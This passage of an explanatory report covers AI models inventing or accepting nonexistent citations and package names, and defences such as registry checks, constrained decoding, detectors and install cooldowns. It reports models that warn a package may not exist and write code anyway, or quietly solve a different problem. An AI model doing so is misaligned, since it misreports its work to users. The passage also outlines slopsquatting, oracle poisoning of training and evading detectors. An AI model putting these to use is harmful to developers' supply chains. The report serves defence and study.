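Stating the threshold matters because the best rate of abstention can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. If the instructions give the penalty, one model can adapt to different penalties. Developers could then test whether it gives fewer but more accurate answers as t rises. Kalai and colleagues want to add such thresholds to the main benchmarks because a separate hallucination test would have little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

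The rule changes how willing a model is to guess, but not how confident it is in the guess. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a package it has invented, it should still answer at every threshold in the table. The rule should therefore prevent more errors with opaque codes, where guesses tend to have low probability, than with invented names that a model repeats every time.

Naboulsi's experiments give the account partial support. He compared three open base models with nine further-trained versions on 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research. The questions were split equally among well-known, obscure and nonexistent works. For the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the fully trained ones.

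Base models look better here partly because they rarely cite anything; one gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers. Most of the increase in fabrication came with the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers. If rewards were the main cause, one would expect the later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, to matter more. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, and it did not. He concludes that rewards may be responsible, but that models may simply be following instructions to supply citations.

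When Naboulsi asked further-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. The exact figures are uncertain because they rely on another model's judgments. With his original labelling method, which missed more fabrications, the rise was from 31.7% to 57.2%.

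Another version of the request included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. This single added instruction reduced the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9% across all twelve models. The drop alone doesn't show that the models left out mainly false citations.

Asking for a fixed number of references also discourages abstention. When Chen and colleagues asked for 15 references instead of 5, the share of correct titles from the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-30B fell from 55.2% to 34.4%, and the share of correct DOIs fell from 33.3% to 20.2%. The first two references in a list were the most accurate. A model that stopped after the references it could recall would make fewer errors, but it would not provide the number the user asked for.

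### Accepting a name that the user supplies

*Refusing the Impossible*, published in September 2026, tests whether models object to impossible programming requests. The researchers wrote 270 such requests and 91 similar ones that had a solution, and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were theoretically impossible, such as lossless compression that shrinks every file. Others named a package or feature that did not exist, including dotenv-vault-lite, the fake npm package that fooled 16 of the models.

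On the impossible requests, 54% of responses contained code that relied on something false, and 31% were refusals. In the other 15%, the model found a legitimate way to help, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The share of responses with code that relied on something false ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

| Request | Models up to 7B | Models of 14–32B | Models of 80B or more |
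|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Names something nonexistent | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Names a nonexistent npm or Rust package | 100% | 90% | 85% |

Larger models were much better than smaller ones at recognising theoretical impossibilities, which follow from general principles that a model can learn. Their advantage was smaller for nonexistent names, which no principle rules out. The smaller models also ran in a compressed form, which may account for part of the difference. Models accepted a correctly spelled fake npm package 94% of the time but a misspelled real package only 14% of the time. A model can correct a misspelling because it resembles a name the model has learned.

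The study classifies false responses by whether the claim is impossible everywhere or only untrue at present, by when a developer's tools would catch the problem, and by how the model behaves. A claim that a nonexistent package exists can be only untrue at present, because someone could still publish the package. Of the false responses, 47% contained code that tries to install, import or call something nonexistent, which would normally fail before the program ran. Another 43% could run but contained a false claim in a comment, a name or the explanation.

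By the third measure, 66% of false responses gave no warning, 13% solved a different problem without saying so, and 1.5% were empty or unusable. In the remaining 19%, the model said that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. These responses are the clearest evidence that a model can detect a problem and report it without acting on it. The percentages are rough because the model that classified the responses agreed with human labels for behaviour only 67% of the time.

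Accepting a false name is different from inventing one. A package name in a user's request is some evidence that the package exists, because people seldom ask for help with packages they have made up. The 94% rate for fake npm packages is therefore a poor guide to how often models invent names unprompted. Churilov measured that rate at 1.7% to 2.9% of JavaScript packages for five newer models. The two tendencies may still be related. Models that went along with more impossible requests also made more things up on solvable ones, with a correlation of 0.64.

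The rate of false responses also varied with how the user phrased the request. Models gave false responses to 64% of requests presented as work on internal documentation, but to 43% of those from users who said they were learning the language. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

### Leaving out only the identifier

A model that is unsure of a paper's DOI can omit it and still give the title and authors, which are usually enough to find the paper. Kalai and colleagues' rule can apply to each field separately. If t is 0.75, a correct field earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. For a model that is 95% sure of a title but only 30% sure of its DOI, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05×3 = 0.8 points for the title and 0.3 − 0.7×3 = −1.8 points for the DOI, so the model should include the title and omit the DOI.

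Models already abstain to some extent. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, they left the DOI out about twice as often as they got it wrong. But in Boudourides's test, gpt-4.1-mini left most DOIs blank and still got all the others wrong.

Software needs a separate confidence estimate for each field to decide which fields of a reference to leave out. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that probes could provide these estimates, but that a single score for the whole reference would not be enough. In their test, models got author names wrong more often than any other field, including the DOI, so a reference without its DOI could still be misleading.

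Forms that require every field can force a model to guess. Chen and colleagues made models fill in five fields per reference, including the DOI, which may have increased the number of invented DOIs. Commands can also force a guess. An assistant can describe a package without naming it, or name a GitHub project without its owner, but it needs the full identifier to install the package or download the project. If it doesn't know the identifier, it can avoid guessing only by looking it up, asking the user or stopping.

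### What abstention costs

Obeso and colleagues made models stop and say "I don't know" whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the answers it gave more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

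When errors are rarer, a probe discards more correct items for each error it removes. On long answers, their best probes caught about 70% of false items and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. Suppose a probe with these rates checks 1,000 DOIs, of which 250 are wrong, and every DOI it flags is discarded. This removes 175 wrong DOIs and 75 right ones, and the error rate among the rest falls from 25% to 10%. If the probe instead checks 1,000 package names, of which 50 are invented, it removes 35 invented names and 95 real ones. The error rate falls from 5% to 1.7%, but almost three real names are lost for each invented one removed.

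The models in *Refusing the Impossible* wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 solvable requests. But MiniMax-M3, which was best at spotting false requests, gave no answer to 28 of its 361 requests, 8 of them solvable, because it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens on reasoning. With eight times the limit, it finished all but five of the 28.

All 17 of those models were open, but *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a broader test of factual knowledge that now covers the leading commercial models. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, so the scoring is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5.

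Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54 out of 100, according to Artificial Analysis, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%, so it guessed on roughly two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of wrong guesses among questions it did not answer correctly, so the most accurate model is not the one that abstains most reliably.

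These scores cover many kinds of facts, and abstaining should harm users less for identifiers than for most other facts. A user who asks for a date and gets no answer learns nothing, but a user who gets a paper's title without its DOI can usually find the DOI with a single search.

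## Checking identifiers against a registry

Software can check identifiers more easily than most factual claims, which no single authority settles. A registry determines which identifiers exist, and a program can usually query it in seconds. This check can catch many wrong identifiers even when the model's output shows no sign of uncertainty.

An *existence check* tests whether a registry has assigned an identifier, and it needs only the registry. A *reference check* tests whether an existing identifier points to what the writer meant, so it also needs a description of the intended item, such as a paper's title or the job a package should do.

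### What an existence check removes

Suppose a model suggests 1,000 package names, of which 950 are right, 40 are unregistered, and 10 exist but are the wrong packages. If software rejects the unregistered names, the error rate among the rest falls from 5.0% to about 1.0%. If attackers register 4 of the 40 beforehand, those 4 pass the check and the error rate is about 1.5%.

| | Right | Registered but wrong | Unregistered | Error rate |
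|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 950 | 10 | 40 | 50/1,000 = 5.0% |
| Existence check | 950 | 10 | 0 | 10/960 ≈ 1.0% |
| Existence check after attackers register four names | 950 | 14 | 0 | 14/964 ≈ 1.5% |

Even 1.5% is much better than 5.0%, but the four extra errors the check misses are more dangerous than the 36 names it removes, which could do little harm.

The example exaggerates how often this happens. At the rate Churilov measured, about 1% in six months, fewer than one of the 40 names would have an owner on average. But attackers can choose which names to register, and would presumably start with the ones that models repeat most.

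The ten wrong packages in the example need not come from an attacker. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python should install tabula-py, but a model may suggest tabula. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up tabula on PyPI and found an unrelated program that formats tables as plain text, last updated in November 2012. In a similar example from *Refusing the Impossible*, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the PyPI package of that name is a machine-learning tool from 2015.

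### Looking names up after generation

The simplest method is to extract the names from a model's finished answer and look each one up. PyPI's server responds with code 200 if a package exists and 404 if it doesn't. Any other response, such as one caused by an outage, doesn't show whether the package exists, so Churilov recorded those names as unknown. Lookups are easy to run in large numbers. He made 14,821 over two days, at no more than one per second to each server, and got no server errors.

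Extracting the right names is harder. Schipper searched a month of his coding agents' transcripts for install commands. His first script also picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" where they appeared next to "install". All three were registered names, so the lookup did not reveal the mistake.

Of the 34 package names the agents actually proposed, only one was missing from the registries. It was argos-mcp, a private package that Schipper had written and never published. The sample is small, but it shows that an existence check can reject a correct name and accept a word that was never meant as a package name.

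The check must also query the right registry. Some invented Python names belong to real JavaScript packages, so someone who searched npm would wrongly accept them.

### Restricting the model to registered names

Software can also stop a model from writing an unregistered name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) presents a program that activates when the model writes "pip install" in a block of code. The program then blocks every token that could not lead to a name on PyPI's list, which had 706,618 entries. It lets the model end the name only when the characters so far match a complete entry.

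To do this quickly, the program converts the list into a map of which characters can follow each beginning of a name. A token usually contains several characters, so the program also stores the spelling of every token and follows both structures together. Building the map for about 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, but the program does this only once and can then load the saved map in under a tenth of a second.

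Liu and colleagues tested five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that another model wrote to provoke invented package names. Without PackMonitor, between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages the models suggested did not exist. With it, every suggested package existed, and responses took 7% to 28% longer, or about 0.06 to 0.58 seconds.

With the other methods, every model still invented some names. Combining retrieval with self-checking lowered CodeLlama's rate of invented names from 6.27% to 1.30%, but the model also suggested fewer packages, 231 instead of 1,004.

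PackMonitor's rate of zero follows from its design, because the researchers checked the names against the same list that the program enforces. The experiment shows that the program works as intended and runs fast enough to use. The researchers did not check whether each package suited the task, so some names may still have been wrong.

In the PackMonitor paper's own example, a model asked to install Protocol Buffers, a Google data format, may write google-protobuf, which is not on the list, instead of the correct package, protobuf. PackMonitor blocks tokens but does not delete what the model has already written, so once the model has written "google-", it can only finish with a different registered name that starts the same way.

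PackMonitor can therefore turn a nonexistent identifier into a misdirected one. In the invented example, it would replace the 40 unregistered names with registered ones. If half of the replacements were wrong, 30 of the 1,000 names would be wrong, or 3.0%. That is about three times the error rate from rejecting the 40, and a later existence check would not catch any of the 30 errors.

The program also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it has to run wherever the model runs. The tested version covers only pip install commands in chat answers, not files that list a project's packages or the full workflow of a coding agent.

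### Scoring packages that exist

Two detectors from 2026 look for suspicious packages among those that pass an existence check. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) describe the first, from June, in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. It reads a program's import lines, converts 15 well-known module names into package names, and looks each one up on PyPI. It then estimates the probability that the model invented the name or that an attacker registered it.

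| What the detector finds | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| Name not registered | 0.98 |
| Lookup failed | 0.50 |
| Registered in the last 180 days, only one release | 0.40 |
| Registered in the last 180 days, no author given | 0.30 |
| Registered in the last 180 days, summary missing or one word long | 0.25 |

If a package fits several of the last three rows, the detector uses the highest probability. A company could, for example, block everything above 0.90 and have a person review anything above 0.20.

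The researchers set the probabilities for recent packages by judgment, and the detector can revise them as people review the packages it flags. It treats a probability of 0.30 as if 3 of 10 earlier packages had proved bad. One false alarm lowers the probability to 3 of 11, or 0.27, and twenty lower it to 3 of 30, or 0.10.

Hillah and colleagues ran 289 prompts through six models. On 189 realistic coding tasks, no model imported a package that did not exist. The other 100 prompts asked for obscure or made-up libraries by name. On these, the rules for recent packages added ten flags, all for pyzenith and chartcraft, two new packages that listed no author. The researchers do not claim that either is malicious, and pyzenith had already had 18 releases. The test shows that the rules can flag packages that an existence check accepts, but not that they catch attacks.

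The answer key treated every registered name as correct, so the detector could not have received credit for catching an attack. All ten extra flags therefore counted as mistakes, and the share of correct flags fell from 95.6% to 91.5%. A plain existence check scored 100% because it was the same test as the answer key. To measure the benefit of a second check, someone has to judge whether each registered package is the right one.

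The August detector in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) also begins by checking whether a package exists. A classifier then scores each registered package on ten features. Eight describe the name, such as whether it contains "super" or "magic", and two come from the package's PyPI record. In tests with two Llama models, the detector flagged 179 of 823 names, of which 89 were not registered on PyPI and 90 were.

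Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the models' invented names were already on PyPI as squatted names or poor-quality lookalikes. Schipper repeats this as evidence that an existence check misses half the attack. The data do not support such a strong claim. The detector reads names from import lines as well as install commands, and 54 of the 90 flags were for pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage. Ignoring capital letters, all six are module names of real packages. For example, "import tabula" is the correct way to load tabula-py, and only "pip install tabula" would be a mistake, but the count combines both cases. Raj and Sahu also did not check whether the remaining registered names were small but legitimate projects.

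These false alarms are a side effect of a security measure. The detector has a list of 24 module names and the packages they come from, but checks it only when PyPI has no package with the module's name. If it checked the list first, an attacker could register a module name such as cv2, and the detector would treat the attacker's package as the real opencv-python. Churilov avoids the problem by treating import lines and install commands separately.

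The classifier may also be easy to fool. A rule that flags any package without a listed maintainer or a GitHub link did about as well as the classifier with all ten features, though some of the test sets contained only two invented names. An attacker can add a GitHub link in minutes, and Raj and Sahu did not test whether doing so would fool the classifier. They found that it tends to flag new, legitimate packages for months after release.

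Software that rejects a name still has to find a better one. Retrying with Llama 3.1 8B when the detector flagged its answer fixed 28 of 114 answers. Passing the failures to Llama 3.3 70B fixed 14 of 85. The larger model often produced the same nonexistent names, so a model from another family might do better.

### Training a model with the registry

Developers can also use a registry to train a model. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called *adaptive unlearning*. A model first writes several programs for a coding request and names the packages they need. Software looks up each name in a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the registered names more probable and the unregistered ones less probable, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.

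The model trains on each batch of answers several times before writing new ones. Once the model stops inventing names in response to a request, it rewords the request and the process continues. Rewording requests makes the model less likely to learn to avoid mistakes only on particular wordings.

| | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 16B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names before training | 21.23% | 27.75% |
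| Invented names after training | 2.56% | 6.13% |
| Average coding score before training | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Average coding score after training | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The initial rates are high because the researchers chose 20 requests that produced many invented names. They tested the models on two rewordings of each request, so the results show that the improvement holds when the requests are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks.

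Both halves of the training matter. The smaller model invented about 12% of names when it was trained only to raise the probability of registered names, or only to lower the probability of unregistered ones.

Registry lookups are an imperfect training signal because they only show whether a name exists. In one of the researchers' examples, the model was asked for a web framework and at first suggested two packages that don't exist, wsgi and asgi. After training, it suggested uvicorn and wsgiref instead. uvicorn is a sensible choice, but wsgiref is part of Python's standard library, so nobody needs to install it. It passed the check because PyPI also has a package called wsgiref.

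An attacker could exploit this weakness by registering an invented name before training begins. The software would label the name as valid, and training would make the model suggest it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning* and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it. They recommend training only on a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such names. The software could also label real packages distributed outside PyPI as invalid, and training would then discourage the model from suggesting them.

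Adaptive unlearning changes the model itself, so it still helps where no other check runs. But both models invented more than 2% of names after training, so unlearning can't replace a check at installation.

### Comparing the record with what was meant

A reference check is straightforward when the writer has a description of what the identifier should refer to. For a DOI, software can fetch the registered record and compare its title, authors and year with those in the reference. It can compare the names of the parties for a court citation, or the name of the substance for a CAS number. Such a comparison would have caught the working DOIs that GPT-4o attached to nonexistent papers.

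Package names are harder to check because a developer often knows only what the package should do. The registry record usually gives a description, release dates and a publisher, and each helps detect a different kind of error.

| Check | Result for tabula | Result for an attacker's new package |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name exist? | Passes | Passes |
| Is the package new? | Passes, since its last release was in 2012 | Fails |
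| Does the description fit the task? | Fails, since it does not read PDFs | Passes if the attacker copies a suitable description |
| Does the publisher match the intended project? | Fails | Fails, unless the attacker has taken over the real publisher's account |

Neither detector from 2026 compares a package's description with the task. Hillah and colleagues' rules apply only to packages registered in the last 180 days, so they would not flag tabula. Raj and Sahu's classifier did flag it, but based on its name and record rather than its purpose.

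Checking the publisher covers both cases, but it requires a trusted source for the intended project, such as its official website. The install command there is usually right, but some companies' own documentation has included unclaimed names.

### Approved lists, lockfiles and waiting periods

Companies can also limit which packages an installer accepts, whether a person or a model suggested them. The strictest policy is an approved list, which allows only packages that someone has reviewed. In the invented example, it would block all four of the attackers' names, and most of the ten wrong packages unless a reviewer had approved them for another purpose. Reviewing each new package before anyone can use it takes time. PackMonitor can enforce such a list instead of all of PyPI.

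Checking packages against a list of known malware is less work, but it can only stop packages that someone has already reported. It would help with the names in Churilov's study that had hosted malware in the past.

A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package a project uses, so later installations get the same versions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that a lockfile would prevent. In January 2026, researchers at the company SafeDep showed that an attacker could publish a harmless script that requires a package without specifying a version. When a reviewer reads the script, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the next run of the script installs it.

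A lockfile preserves the choice of package even if that choice was wrong. If an agent adds tabula instead of tabula-py, the lockfile will pin tabula.

A waiting period, or *cooldown*, stops an installer from using any version of a package until that version has been public for a set time. According to Willison (2026), pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to the npm installer, introduced cooldowns in September 2025, and Python's pip followed in January 2026. npm has since added one too.

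The evidence for waiting periods comes mostly from attacks on existing packages. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* that William Woodruff, a developer who promoted the idea, examined ten attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Datadog Security Labs notes that the malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, were discovered in about three hours. Tassio (2026) studied how long people took to detect the malware listed in GitHub's database of security advisories, and recommends waiting eight days.

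Attacks through invented names may take longer to discover. Many people could notice a problem in a package as widely used as axios, but one that only an occasional AI user installs may attract little attention. GitHub's database can't show how long undiscovered malware lasts. LWN reports that Woodruff himself calls cooldowns "not a panacea" because some attackers will evade detection.

It also matters which tool applies the delay. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating packages, has offered a cooldown since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found 135 early adopters. Among those that kept a general delay, seven days was the most common choice, at 64.3% of settings. The study did not measure whether the delays prevented attacks. Dependabot's delay covers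 only updates to packages that a project already uses, so unlike a delay in the installer, it would not stop a developer from adding an invented name.

### Private names, new items and outages

A lookup can fail even when the identifier is real, because many companies use private packages that are missing from public registries, as argos-mcp was. A check should query the same registries as the installer. Looking up a private name only on PyPI can also produce a false approval, because an attacker may have published a public package with the same name, as in dependency confusion.

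A check that uses a saved list, as Churilov's did at first, can mistake identifiers registered after the list was saved for invented ones. An outdated list would do more harm in PackMonitor, because it would prevent the model from writing a newer package's name at all. Live lookups mostly solve this problem, although Hillah and colleagues warn that a new name may take time to become visible everywhere.

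A new, legitimate package can look exactly like a new malicious one in the registry, so rules based on age will flag both and a waiting period will block both. pnpm and Yarn let users exempt packages they trust, such as those from projects they already know, but exempting a name that only a model has suggested would remove the protection these checks are meant to provide.

The software needs a fallback for when the registry is unavailable. Hillah and colleagues give a name that can't be checked a probability of 0.5 and leave the decision to whoever uses the detector. For an install command, stopping and trying again later is safer, since a short delay does much less harm than running an attacker's code. For a list of references, the software can keep the DOI and mark it as unchecked.

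### Agents that do not check

A coding agent may have a tool that would find the right identifier and still not use it. In Spira and colleagues' tests, assistants that skipped the web search nearly always gave the wrong GitHub address. The researchers suggest giving assistants examples of plans that begin with a search, or changing the download tool so that it always runs a search first. Changing the tool should be more reliable because it does not depend on the model's choice. A waiting period in the installer has the same advantage, as long as the agent can't change the settings.

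*Refusing the Impossible* proposes also using the model's own warning to trigger a check. When a model says that a package might not exist but writes the code anyway, software could hold back the code and look up the name. The software would still need to check names that come without a warning, because most false responses included none.
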